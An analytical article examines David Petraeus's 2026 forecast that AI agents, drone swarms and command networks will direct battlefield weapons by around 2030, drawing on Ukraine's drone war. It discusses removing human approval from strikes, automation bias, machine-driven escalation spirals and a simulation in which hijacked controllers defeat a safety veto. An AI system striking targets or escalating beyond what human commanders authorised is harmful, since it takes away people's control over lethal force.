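# David Petraeus's forecast that AI networks will direct battlefield weapons by 2030

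## What Petraeus forecast and what the words mean

David Petraeus is a retired four-star US Army general who commanded American and allied forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, then ran the Central Intelligence Agency, and now works for an investment firm. In interviews and speeches in 2026, he predicted that armies would soon hand much of the fighting to machines. Drones would fly without pilots, groups of them would coordinate among themselves, and software would take over part of the work of the officers who plan battles. In October 2026 the press added a date to the forecast, reporting that AI could begin to direct battlefield weapons by 2030. This differs slightly from what Petraeus said.

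### The podcast, the interview and the headline

Petraeus gave the 2030 date on *Forecast 2050*, an interview podcast about the next 25 years from Nebular, a New York venture capital firm. TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) quotes him telling the host, Nebular general partner Finn Murphy, "Just four years from now, we will have autonomous systems." He was a little more careful about the next step, saying, "I think we will have the beginning of autonomous systems of autonomous systems." He said of headquarters, "we will have AI agents, so you'll have agentic AI staff officers."

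Here, an autonomous system is a machine that can carry out its task without a human at the controls, within limits people set beforehand. A system of autonomous systems is a group of these machines working as one. An AI agent is software that takes a goal and works through the steps by itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers one request at a time.

TechSpot published its article on 9 October 2026 and gave no date for the episode. MyPodcastData's *Forecast 2050* page lists the show's releases up to 22 April 2026, and Petraeus appears in none of them. The episode therefore came out between those dates, so "four years from now" means 2030.

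TechSpot quotes Petraeus as saying that "generic artificial intelligence staff officers" "will never sleep, never eat, never take a break." "Generic" is very probably a transcription error for "agentic," which sounds almost the same as "a generic." "Generic" is an odd word to use in praise, and Petraeus called the same officers "agentic" in the other quotation and again in a September interview with the Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine. A generic assistant could be any chatbot, while an agentic one carries out a series of tasks on its own.

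Petraeus also expected recursive learning, in which AI models improve themselves using material they already hold, to help bring about these changes. TechSpot noted that he gave no details of how a military system would do this or how anyone would test it.

The part of the forecast about weapons comes from an interview Petraeus gave to CNBC, the US business channel, in May 2026. According to TechSpot, he described a network in which autonomous sensors send battlefield data to a central command system, which then directs the weapons with "little or no human involvement". The wording is TechSpot's paraphrase, and TechSpot attached no year to it. The headline combines this description, its most alarming content, with a date from a different conversation.

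The connection does not misrepresent Petraeus's views, because he made it himself in the RBC-Ukraine interview, which InternetUA's *Екс-директор ЦРУ* (2026) reported on 16 September. He said, in words translated back from Ukrainian, that the world is "not too far" from autonomous systems made up of other autonomous systems, fighting one another, with agentic AI running everything and in effect giving the directions. His example was air defence, where software merges data from every sensor into one precise picture of the sky and a battle-management system works from that picture autonomously. He expected to see the same on the ground.

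But "not too far" is vague, and so are his other statements about timing. On 1 September he told an audience at the House of Lords in London to expect fully autonomous systems "in the months and years ahead", the UK Defence Journal reported. On 23 October, two weeks after the TechSpot headline, he said at a summit in New Delhi that commanders could have several agents working for them "at some point", according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Sees AI Agents Combining Sensors for Air Defense* (2026). The year 2030 comes from one answer in one podcast. In the words TechSpot quoted, he linked that year to autonomous machines, the beginning of networks of them and AI staff officers, but did not mention who or what would give the order to fire.

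### Petraeus's career and his stakes

Petraeus's military career lasted more than 37 years and ended with six consecutive commands as a general officer, five of them in combat, according to *General (Retd) David H Petraeus*, a profile by RUSI, the London defence institute where he is Senior Vice-President. The commands included the 2007 "surge" of US troops in Iraq, US Central Command (which runs American operations in the Middle East) and the coalition forces in Afghanistan. The Senate confirmed him as CIA director by 94 votes to none. He resigned in November 2012 after his affair with his biographer became public, as Primack (2013) recounted in *Fortune*, and joined the private equity firm KKR the next year.

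In April 2026 Petraeus visited Ukrainian units near the front and told CBS News, in *Ex-CIA director David Petraeus says U.S. needs to learn "whole new concept ..." from Ukraine*, that the "real genius" lay in "how they're pulling it all together". He meant Delta, a Ukrainian digital platform that combines surveillance, targeting and strikes. The Kyiv Post's *Ex-CIA Director Says US Must Learn ‘New Concept of Warfare’ From Ukraine* reports him saying that Delta lets Ukrainian forces watch and attack targets across large parts of the battlefield in near real time. According to the summary of RUSI's *Episode 128*, a podcast he recorded in September, unmanned systems cause nearly 90% of Russia's killed and wounded on the front line, and Ukraine builds around eight million drones a year.

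Nearly all of this is done by remote control. At the House of Lords, Petraeus credited "remotely piloted systems" with most of the Russian casualties. The ground vehicles he described to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, are also driven remotely. They take ammunition and food forward and sometimes bring the wounded back. His visits therefore make him a good witness to what cheap drones and a shared digital map can do together, but he is mostly extrapolating about machines that need no pilot, as anyone would have to.

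Petraeus's financial interests lie in the same field. He is a partner at KKR and chairs the KKR Global Institute, which the firm created in 2013. When KKR announced the appointment, co-founder Henry Kravis linked it to work on the "investment implications of public policy". Petraeus also sits on the boards of Optiv, a cybersecurity company, and OneStream, which makes finance software. He chairs the international advisory board of Advanced Navigation, an Australian maker of navigation equipment, some of it for unmanned vehicles.

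Petraeus also has investments to consider. The Delphi Economic Forum's *David H. Petraeus* describes him as a venture investor in some 20 startups. One is Hypori, a security firm that sells to government and business; Intelligence Community News' *Hypori receives investment from David Petraeus* includes his endorsement of its product. StartupIntros (2026), an aggregator of funding news, lists him among the investors in a $136 million round for Defense Unicorns, which supplies software to the US military. An aggregator is weak evidence for a shareholding, and none of the companies named here sells armed drones. Still, an investor with this portfolio benefits from heavy spending on military software. He was also speaking to audiences interested in investment, since the podcast belongs to a venture capital firm and CNBC's viewers follow markets.

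Petraeus's interest in the outcome does not make his forecast false, but it is a reason to discount his claims about how fast change will come and how smoothly the technology will work, since an interested person could most easily get these wrong without lying. People with different interests expect something similar. Ukraine's defence AI chief, whose interest is in winning a war, foresees AI systems merging into unified networks that speed up battlefield decisions, according to Reuters' *Ukraine's Defense AI Chief Predicts 'New Paradigm' of Warfare* (2026). Petraeus is also not simply promoting the technology. He told the House of Lords that buying better technology would bring no lasting advantage by itself and that the US still lacks a concept of war to go with it, as The National (2026) reported.

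His experience also qualifies him to judge some parts of the forecast better than others. He ran some of the largest military headquarters of his generation, so his opinion of what a staff does, and which of that work a machine could take over, deserves weight. But he left the army in 2011, years before language models, the technology behind today's AI agents, could draft a plan. He relies on engineers and soldiers to tell him whether the software now works.

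### One drone strike, step by step

Most of the terms in this debate describe who does what in a single attack, so an example helps. An army brigade holds a line along a river. A howitzer is hidden in a wood twelve kilometres away, behind the enemy's positions.

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to checking the result of an attack the kill chain. For example, a reconnaissance drone flies over a wood and its camera picks up the heat of a gun barrel. An analyst studies the image and identifies the object as a gun rather than a tractor. The drone stays overhead to track the gun while an officer decides to attack and chooses the weapon. A pilot then flies a small explosive drone into the gun, and the first drone films the wreckage to confirm that the gun was destroyed.

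Much of the middle of the chain is the work of a staff, the officers who help a commander understand the situation and turn decisions into orders. The intelligence officer works out what the howitzer is doing there, the logistics officer knows how many drones are left, and the operations officer knows which units are free. Together they give the commander several possible plans, which the military calls courses of action. The brigade could hit the howitzer now, follow the supply trucks back to the ammunition store and hit that, or save its drones for tomorrow.

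An AI staff officer is a software agent that does some of this work, tracking the situation and drafting and comparing plans. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, lists the attractions as a faster tempo, more courses of action and a lighter mental load on the commander and staff. Sources differ on how much the agent decides. Military Strategy Magazine defines agentic staff processing as letting machines "make staff decisions autonomously in pursuit of an objective". In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, people stay in the headquarters to verify what the machines recommend and to take over if the networks fail. Petraeus's phrase covers both arrangements, but in New Delhi he described the agents as aides to commanders, which is closer to the CSIS version.

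Under remote control, the pilot steers the explosive drone all the way over a radio link or a cable, and if the link breaks, the drone is usually lost. With partial autonomy, the pilot marks the howitzer on the screen and software guides the drone over the last stretch. With full autonomy, an officer sets limits (this wood, artillery only, until six o'clock), and the drone searches for the gun, recognises it and attacks it without anyone marking it.

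Petraeus does not always distinguish between the last two. He described a "truly autonomous" system to RBC-Ukraine as one that, after launch, moves to the target with no further human intervention and does what its makers programmed it to do. Cruise missiles have done that for decades. The Kyiv Post reported that he expects machines to execute missions that human operators have defined, which might or might not leave the choice of target to the machine.

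Human control over an attack is separate from how the drone flies. Suppose a drone has found a howitzer by itself. If it sends back a picture and circles until a sergeant presses "approve", there is a human in the loop. If it attacks in twenty seconds unless the sergeant presses "stop", the human is on the loop. The difference matters much more when one sergeant is watching forty drones, because any attack the sergeant doesn't stop in time goes ahead. A human on the loop also needs a working link, so an enemy who jams the radio removes the human's ability to stop the attack.

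Having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that someone checks each target carefully. If the software has been right two hundred times, a sergeant may approve the next target without looking closely at the picture, even if it shows a tractor. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

The air-defence network in the September interview sounds like a human on the loop, with a person watching while everything happens "very, very fast". But the Ukrainian text uses the pronoun *вона* for whoever then hands out the targets ("deal with this, deal with that"), and it could refer to either the human or the system because both nouns are feminine. The passage therefore leaves open the question in dispute about Petraeus's forecast, which is whether a person gives the machines their orders or watches while the system does.

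Two more terms, "swarm" and "autonomous formation", describe groups of machines. The drones in a swarm share what they see and divide the work. If the brigade sends twelve, two might go for the howitzer and one for its radar, while another hangs back to film. Twelve drones flown separately by twelve pilots are not a swarm. An autonomous formation is the same idea on the scale of a military unit, and it can mix aircraft with ground vehicles or boats. TechSpot reported that Petraeus has spoken of platoon- or battalion-sized groups that coordinate without human intervention. A platoon of soldiers has some thirty or forty people, and a battalion has several hundred.

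The command network above all this is the software that gathers data from every sensor, matches each target to a weapon that can reach it, and passes on the order. Delta links surveillance to strikes, but people still make the decisions. The network in the CNBC description would be new because it would give the order itself.

### Four claims and how to test them

The forecast contains four separate claims, and each could come true without the others. For example, the brigade could have an AI staff officer but no autonomous drones. The table gives each claim a test that an outsider could apply at the end of 2030.

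| Claim | Met if, by the end of 2030 | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single weapons choose and strike targets without a human in the moment | At least one army routinely uses in combat a weapon that searches an area, picks a target and hits it, with nobody approving that target | Mines; missiles sent to a point or object that a person chose; trials |
| 2. Groups of such machines coordinate among themselves | At least one army has in service a unit of thirty or more machines that share out tasks without a pilot each, and has used it in combat or in an exercise that outsiders watched | Many drones with one pilot each; pre-programmed displays; a manufacturer's demonstration |
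| 3. AI agents do staff work | At least one headquarters of brigade size or larger relies, in real operations, on agents that carry a staff task from start to finish | Chatbots that summarise documents on request; experiments and war games |
| 4. A command network directs weapons with little or no human involvement | In at least one war, software matches targets on the ground to weapons and sends the order, and most of these strikes go ahead without a person approving each one | Software that proposes targets for approval; automatic defence against incoming missiles and drones |

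The exclusions keep old technology from fulfilling the forecast. Land mines have always killed without human approval. Dean Korsak, a retired US Air Force officer, told Task & Purpose that a mine, once in place, "cannot distinguish friend from foe" and is hard to recall. A mine doesn't choose its target, so the test for single weapons requires the weapon to search for a target and choose it. Warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since around 1980, so the test for command networks excludes that kind of defence, even though air defence is Petraeus's favourite example.

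Petraeus qualified some of his claims more than others, and the tests reflect this. He said "we will have autonomous systems", so the test for single weapons is routine use. He promised only "the beginning" of systems of systems, so one unit in one army is enough for groups. That threshold could arguably be lower, at a dozen drones in a trial company, or higher, at a battalion. The test uses thirty machines in a unit in service because thirty is the bottom of his own range and an army has to fund and record such a unit. He promised AI staff officers without qualification, but "staff officer" is a vague term, so the test requires AI to do a whole task, such as drafting and comparing courses of action, that officers check but do not redo.

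"Little" is harder to define than "beginning". If a network proposes four hundred targets a day and an officer approves each in three seconds, there is formally a human in the loop every time. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that people will "always make final decisions on what to shoot", as TechSpot reported, and that would still be true here. Yet most people would call three seconds little involvement. Under the test, such a network counts as a miss because a person still has to act before anything fires, but an honest scorer would record the approval time alongside the verdict.

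Secrecy complicates the tests for both single weapons and command networks. A video of a drone hitting a howitzer looks the same whether a pilot, a sergeant pressing a button or nobody approved the target. Evidence would have to come from the drone's software and logs, from investigators with access to them, or from an official admission. An army that has removed the human has reasons to hide it, and its enemy has reasons to make the accusation even without evidence. Staff work and groups of weapons leave more of a paper trail, in budgets, unit names and manuals. Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan argue in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Hvylya summarised, that autonomy is above all a problem of command design, and new command designs need new doctrine and organisations.

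If the command network has not arrived by the end of 2030, that would count against the headline more than against Petraeus. The words "little or no human involvement" are TechSpot's paraphrase, and the date came from a different conversation.

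## The argument from machine speed and jamming

Petraeus gave his reasons at length in *The Autonomous Battlefield*, an essay he wrote with Isaac Flanagan, published in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026. The essay gives no year for its predictions, only "very soon" and "over time", but readers can examine its argument step by step.

They write that both armies in Ukraine jam radio links so heavily that no commander can count on steering a drone all the way to its target. A machine whose software keeps working after the link fails will beat one that stops. Groups of such machines, coordinating among themselves, will act faster than an enemy that must get approval for every strike through a chain of command. They conclude that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose".

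The essay uses "autonomy" for two situations. In one, a person steers the machine until jamming cuts the link, and then onboard software takes over. In the other, which the essay calls autonomy from launch, the machine works alone from the start, adapts to what it encounters and chooses among actions the commander has authorised. The essay concedes that autonomy from launch exists "only in fledgling form", with thousands of drones able to find and strike a target without continuous control, compared with millions that are remotely controlled.

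### What jamming supports

Jamming is the best-documented part of the case. Petraeus told CBS News in April that it weakens remotely piloted drones across a belt of roughly 20 miles around the front. Some drones use a fibre-optic cable instead of radio, but the cable limits their range. He expects "algorithmically piloted drones that you can't jam". That may be true of their steering, but an enemy who can't cut the link will try to fool the software instead. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns of deceptive inputs and corrupted training data.

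The essay also contains a counterexample. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked near Kharkiv using only unmanned machines, all under human control, and lost none of them to Russian jamming because of careful planning and disciplined communications. Jamming therefore makes remote control difficult and unreliable, but not impossible.

Jamming is a strong argument for drones that fly themselves but a weaker one for drones that pick their own targets, and the claim about single weapons is about picking targets. Suppose the explosive drone sent after the howitzer loses its link to the pilot two kilometres short of the wood. If the pilot has already marked the gun on the screen, software can finish the flight, and a person still chose the target. If the drone's camera hasn't yet found the gun, an officer may still have approved that gun, in that wood, from the reconnaissance drone's picture.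 The drone has to choose for itself only if the gun has moved or nobody had found it before launch. Jamming does support the claim for mobile targets, which include most things worth hitting near a front.

Drones in a swarm also need links to each other. A jammer can hurt a swarm more than a lone drone, according to *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025), because one broken link can cascade into the loss of the whole network. But the short distances between drones make their links harder to jam. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a drone receives a neighbour's signal from 50 metres away (12,000 ÷ 50)² = 57,600 times more strongly than the signal from a pilot's equally powerful transmitter 12 kilometres away. A jammer therefore needs 57,600 times more power to drown out the neighbour than to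 drown out the pilot.

Drones can also coordinate without communicating, by watching one another as birds in a flock do. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) calls such swarms inherently immune to jamming but less well coordinated. They will have trouble agreeing which drone takes the howitzer and which takes the radar, for example. The same review cites a study in which drones trained under simulated jamming completed 40% more missions than drones using traditional protocols. Jamming is therefore some reason to use groups of drones, though mostly small groups flying close together.

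Jamming is a reason to let the machines make decisions themselves, so it is closer to an objection to the command network Petraeus described to CNBC, which would centralise those decisions. Sensor data has to reach the centre and orders have to get back out, and a jammer that stops a pilot in a bunker from reaching a drone also stops software in the same bunker. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) adds that an enemy can detect and locate a central command link from its emissions alone, and that no central picture can cover every part of a group once terrain has split it up.

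CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, distinguishes autonomy on the drone from the command software above it. Autonomy on the drone removes what they call the "tether", its dependence on a continuous link. They argue that the software is needed because people can't process the data from thousands of machines at once. That is a reasonable basis for expecting command networks, and it doesn't depend on jamming.

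A network could also work over unreliable links by sending orders while it has a connection and collecting results when the connection returns. Jamming matters least in air defence, Petraeus's favourite example of a command network, because radars and launchers can be placed on the defender's own ground and connected by cable.

### Where the minutes go

The argument from speed starts with the many steps in human command. Staff officers develop options, a commander deliberates and issues orders, and subordinates relay them to the pilots. Petraeus and Flanagan expect autonomous formations to shorten this whole process. How much an army gains by removing the approval step depends on what else takes time.

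The figures below are invented for illustration. The explosive drone takes a minute to launch and flies at 60 kilometres an hour. Approving a strike on the howitzer takes five minutes. In the last case, one officer spends ten seconds on each incoming drone, and the defenders have enough interceptors for all of them.

| Target | Find and identify | Approve | Launch and fly | Total | Total without approval | Time saved |
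|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howitzer hidden in a wood 12 km away | 42 min | 5 min | 13 min | 60 min | 55 min | 8% |
| Howitzer that has just fired, with an armed drone overhead | 1 min | 5 min | 1 min | 7 min | 2 min | 71% |
| Thirty incoming drones, approved one by one | 10 s | 300 s | 40 s | 350 s | 50 s | 86% |

Finding the hidden gun takes most of the hour, so putting more drones in the air would save far more time than having fewer officers approve the strike. Approval might add no delay, because the brigade could launch first and let the officer decide during the twelve-minute flight, provided the link holds. An army that expects jamming to break the link has to get the decision made before launch, when approval does add delay, so the arguments from jamming and speed reinforce each other.

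If a drone strike takes seven minutes with human approval and two without, removing approval changes the result only when the target stays in the open for between two and seven minutes. When a gun crew fires and drives off after six minutes, the drone hits the gun only if it doesn't have to wait for approval. If the crew needs ten minutes to pack up, the drone hits either way, and if it needs ninety seconds, the drone misses either way.

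The officer would not have time to stop all thirty drones by approving intercepts one by one. Say the drones arrive ninety seconds after detection. An interceptor needs forty seconds to reach its target, so it must launch within fifty, and by then the officer has approved only four. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* argues that in a mass attack like this, requiring human approval for every intercept can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set beforehand. But the officer could also approve the whole wave at once. That takes ten seconds, and every interceptor arrives with half a minute to spare. Much of the delay that the article attributes to human approval comes from approving each intercept separately.

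Some reported figures suggest that the slow case is common. In *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* (Hauschild, 2026), Petraeus says that pilots now sit at the joystick for 30 to 60 minutes at a time. A five-minute approval adds between a twelfth and a sixth to that. Bondar and Mande count three to six people per drone for a typical front-line strike, which is a lot of labour, but the chain of command is short because one of those people is the commander who decides to attack.

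The long chain occurs in larger operations, where a staff may need hours to draft and compare plans. An AI staff officer could save many of those hours while the commander still made the decision, so the argument from speed supports the claim about staff work at least as well as the claim about command networks. However, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that cyber operations run much more slowly than their individual attacks because people and bureaucracies have to decide what they want, and that handing decisions to very capable machines might not remove the delay.

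Petraeus made a different and stronger argument for swarms at the House of Lords in September. He said that removing "the constraint imposed by the number of human pilots" would allow operations on a far greater scale, the UK Defence Journal reported. This argument does not depend on reaction times. An army with a thousand pilots and ten thousand drones would clearly benefit from drones that fly themselves, even if an officer approves every target.

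The essay concludes that the side which waits will lose. To support this, it would need to show how many strikes fail because approval comes late and how many bad strikes approval prevents, but it gives neither number. The conclusion also depends on the faster side having enough machines, which could easily matter more than speed. The forecast could still come true even if the conclusion is false. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that fear of an enemy's delegation to AI may speed up delegation more than the technology's real progress does, so armies could remove the human because they believe Petraeus.

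### Orders written before the fight

If people cannot approve each strike in time, commanders have to make the decisions beforehand. Petraeus and Flanagan want commanders to spend less effort controlling machines in battle and more on programming them. The commander's order would specify which targets the machines may attack, where and between what times, which actions are prohibited, and when to break off. It would also cover what to do if the communications link fails or the machines meet something the commander did not anticipate. People would watch the mission and could redirect it or call it off while communications lasted.

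Officers already delegate more loosely to people. According to War on the Rocks, the US Army's doctrine of mission command lets subordinates make decisions based on competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the commander's intent. A lieutenant who understands the purpose of an attack can drop the plan when it stops making sense. Software can't yet do that reliably because present systems do not accurately interpret intent, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. An order to software must therefore spell out what the lieutenant would have worked out from the commander's intent.

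The essay's example is an order to strike enemy armoured vehicles moving within a defined corridor, with human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. The machine checks that the object is an armoured vehicle, that it belongs to the enemy, that it is moving inside the corridor, that the time is within the permitted hours, and that the nearest hospital or school on the map is more than 500 metres away. If all these conditions are met, the machine fires. If only the distance check fails, it requests human confirmation.

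The order must specify whether the distance limit applies when the machine decides or when the weapon lands. Suppose a tank is 600 metres from a school and driving towards it at 36 kilometres an hour, or ten metres a second. If the drone takes twenty seconds to reach the tank, the explosion happens 400 metres from the school.

A harder problem is that the system needs a link to ask a person for approval, and the essay proposes the system because the enemy has cut that link. Petraeus and Flanagan insist that commanders program fail-safes in advance, but they don't say what the system should do when it gets no answer. If it treats silence as approval, the rule protects nobody. Treating silence as refusal is surely the right default, but it would let tanks shelter in any school once somebody jammed the link.

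The refuge can be large. A circle with a radius of 500 metres covers about 0.79 square kilometres. In a corridor 10 kilometres long and 2 wide, five such circles that don't overlap cover a fifth of the ground. Fifteen, which a fair-sized town could have, cover 59%. An enemy who learns the rule will drive from school to school. An army that intends to keep the rule has to accept this, and commanders under pressure may be tempted to shrink the radius.

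The instructions given to a machine will not cover every situation. An armoured ambulance in the corridor would pass every check for a valid target unless the software could recognise its markings through mud. So would an enemy vehicle that friendly troops had captured an hour earlier and were driving back. A clinic that opened in a cellar the night before would not be on any map. Hauschild reported that Russia agreed on 5 September 2026 to a temporary ceasefire so that American envoys could visit Moscow. A machine that was out of contact when such an agreement took effect would keep searching for targets until its time limit ran out, which is a good reason to keep time limits short.

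The obvious safeguard is an instruction to hold fire in any unexpected situation. Today's software is less able to follow this instruction than any other in the order, because it can't reliably tell when a situation is unexpected. It would classify the ambulance as a target without flagging the situation as unexpected. The Modern War Institute (2026) notes that machine-learning systems recognise patterns reliably only in conditions like those of their training. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that outside those conditions they give confident but wrong answers, which neither operators nor the systems can dependably catch in time.

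Other limits are much easier to enforce. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a coast against an intruding drone. No mission could start without a human authorisation for that particular threat, and the authorisation expired after fifteen seconds. The confirmation of a threat expired after ten seconds, so an officer who took twenty could not approve a mission unless the sensors had confirmed the threat again. In 60 test runs with contradictory evidence, stale evidence or no authorisation, the system never released a mission.

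The team then attacked its own software with forged missions and hijacked controllers. The safety veto prevented no collisions when the hijacked controller was itself responsible for obeying it, but prevented all of them when a separate gate stood between the controller and the autopilot. This was only a simulation, but the lesson should also apply to preset limits. A separate device that the main software cannot overrule can enforce a boundary, an altitude or a deadline, but nobody knows how to build one that can determine who is an enemy.

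### Waiting for approval and human command

Petraeus and Flanagan write that the side waiting for human approval will lose, but in the same essay they write that "Human command will never disappear." The two statements are consistent if approval and command are different acts at different times. Approval is given during the fight, for each strike. A commander, in the essay's sense, sets the purpose and limits, mostly before the fight, and answers for the result afterwards. Machines take over execution, which for Petraeus and Flanagan includes targeting, timing and the strike itself.

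Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, develops a version of this idea. She borrows from medicine, where patients write advance care directives that tell doctors what to do when the patient can no longer decide. A commander would write an "advance control directive" with expert advice and no time pressure. To take responsibility for it, the commander would first have to work with the system in trials and exercises, including simulations that slow the machines down until a person can follow each decision. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for this.

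The comparison shows the scheme's difficulties as well as its appeal. A commander's directive concerns people who never agreed to it, whereas a patient's concerns the patient's own body. An enemy can also study the commander's directive and look for gaps, which a disease cannot do.

On this reading, human command is compatible with a war in which no human approves any strike. If a network matches a tank in the corridor to a drone and sends the order under limits people set the night before, Petraeus can say the strike was under human command, and it still counts towards the claim about command networks. "Human command will never disappear" therefore does not weaken the forecast. The power to call off a mission adds little human control, because jamming removes that power. Even when the link is intact, Americans for Responsible Innovation expects supervision at machine speed to decay into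 rubber-stamping.

A remaining difficulty is that Petraeus and Flanagan want humans to judge whether a strike serves or undermines political objectives. That can depend on the individual strike, in which case somebody would have to look at it to decide. They could reply that commanders can decide for whole classes of target, for example by allowing strikes on tanks but not on bridges. That is probably good enough for tanks in open country, but it often wouldn't be in a counterinsurgency, the kind of war Petraeus knows best.

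### Escalation, institutions and lost judgement

Petraeus and Flanagan themselves raise the danger of escalation. One side's machines open fire, the other side's automatic defences reply in kind, and within minutes both are in an exchange that no commander intended. Simple firing rules on both sides are enough to cause this, even without an AI model that tends to escalate, as researchers have found some do in simulated crises. If each side's machines answer every shot with two, and each reply takes thirty seconds, one mistaken shot leads to a tenth reply of 1,024 shots five minutes later.

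A cap on the number of shots would stop the spiral, and a commander can preset one. But each side sets its limits in secret, so nobody can test how the two sets will interact. A few minutes of unplanned fire could start a war between armed forces that are not yet fighting, but would change little on a front where both armies are already firing everything they have. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that countries are likelier to step back from the brink of nuclear war when they have time for sustained thought, though it allows that autonomous systems might sometimes give them more time. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep human approval in a standoff, but it gives little reason to expect armies to keep it in a long war.

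Jon Lindsay raises a more fundamental objection in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He argues that AI makes prediction, broadly meaning the filling in of missing information, easier, and that this makes good data and clear judgement about an organisation's goals more valuable. Companies get both from stable institutions such as shared standards, enforceable contracts and agreed goals. War breaks out where institutions are weak, and the enemy works to spoil the data. AI's success in business is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in combat.

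Lindsay tests this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that machine learning can take over. The task should turn well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, with plenty of examples to learn from and clear feedback. It should not change quickly or depend on long chains of common-sense reasoning, detailed explanations or physical dexterity. Errors should be tolerable. He finds war a bad fit for nearly all of these conditions.

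Spotting a tank in the corridor suits machine learning better than war in general does. The input is an image, the output is "tank" or "not a tank", drones have filmed a great many tanks, and a second drone can film the result. But explanation is a problem, because investigators will want to know why the machine fired, and instability is a worse one. Petraeus and Flanagan write that a technique that works on Monday may be obsolete by Friday. They use this to argue for moving fast, but it also means the training data may be out of date within a week.

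Lindsay accepts that armies can automate well-defined tasks when an institution supports them, and he expects the best results in logistics, administration and intelligence analysis. A defender of the essay could reply that doctrine, training and preset limits are institutions, and that most of the essay is a call for them. On that view, the two sides disagree mainly about how much of a war an army can make orderly. A corridor with a list of permitted targets is an attempt to impose order on one area, and Lindsay predicts that the enemy will respond by moving the fight to where the software has no training. The tanks beside the school would be an example.

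He also revives a warning from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only when programmers repair it in the field, and that a missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. Ukraine now updates its drone software every two weeks, according to Petraeus and Flanagan. Programmers therefore have time to make repairs during a long war, though they would not yet have had it in the first week of a new one.

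Lindsay wrote when ChatGPT was new, and his account of what the software can do is now more dated than his account of what commanders need to know before they can use it. His argument applies most strongly to the command network, which would have to weigh targets against each other and could do so only if somebody had already decided what matters. It applies only weakly to single weapons with a narrow job. Its implications for staff work are mixed, because much of that work is routine, but he thinks even routine staff work takes constant judgement.

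In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (2026), Amber Brittain-Hale and Pieter Soldaat argue that officers acquire *coup d'œil* by making decisions under uncertainty, and lose it if software makes the decisions for them. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation at a glance. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. If every headquarters uses similar models, all of them may miss the same surprise. The design of the software can also hide political choices. Somebody has to choose the 500-metre figure, and a commander who inherits it as a default setting may never ask why it isn't 300 or 800.

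Command by preset limits would demand much judgement, which is why Petraeus and Flanagan call education the "deepest problem". Writing rules in advance is a different skill from reading a fight as it happens, but a commander needs to be able to read a fight to write good rules. Somebody who has never seen an armoured ambulance come down a road full of tanks is unlikely to write a rule about it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want academies to make officers argue against the machine's advice, write down their reasons and practise working without the software, all of which gives up some of the speed the software was bought to provide. The loss of judgement would also come slowly, because the officers who write the limits in 2030 will still have learned their trade in operations that people ran, but their successors will lack that experience.

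## How much autonomy the war in Ukraine has shown

Petraeus and Flanagan estimated that thousands of drones can find and strike a target without continuous control, while people steer millions. Ukraine is the best place to check this because the two armies there use everything from hand-flown drones to machines that pick their own targets. There is strong evidence from the fighting that a drone can finish an attack after losing contact with its pilot. The evidence for drones that choose their own targets is weaker, and there is very little for swarms.

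### Drones with a pilot

People steering drones by remote control still do most of the killing. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) reports the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's count up to late October. The monthly totals range from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March, with 32,739 in September, according to h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026). The ministry says Delta holds a video of every hit and that Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, verified each one. The totals cover drones of every kind, so they don't show how much of the drone warfare was autonomous.

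The filmed hits also fall short of the nearly 90% of front-line casualties that Petraeus attributes to unmanned systems. NATO put total Russian casualties in September at more than 50,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Loses More Than 50,000 Troops in September*, so the filmed hits make up at most 65%. For the true share to be 90%, drones must have killed or wounded another 12,000 men that month in unverified hits.

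Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, says his pilots count only losses verified in Delta and that the real toll is higher (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). The two counts may also define a casualty differently, since Rushton describes the March total as soldiers killed or "irrecoverably wounded". Kirichenko (2025) put the drones' share of battlefield casualties at 70–80%, which is probably closer to the truth than either extreme. Russia publishes no figures for comparison.

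Ground robots are still a smaller part of the war, but their use is growing quickly. Ukrainian units ran more than 30,000 missions with them in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). The total includes supply runs and evacuations.

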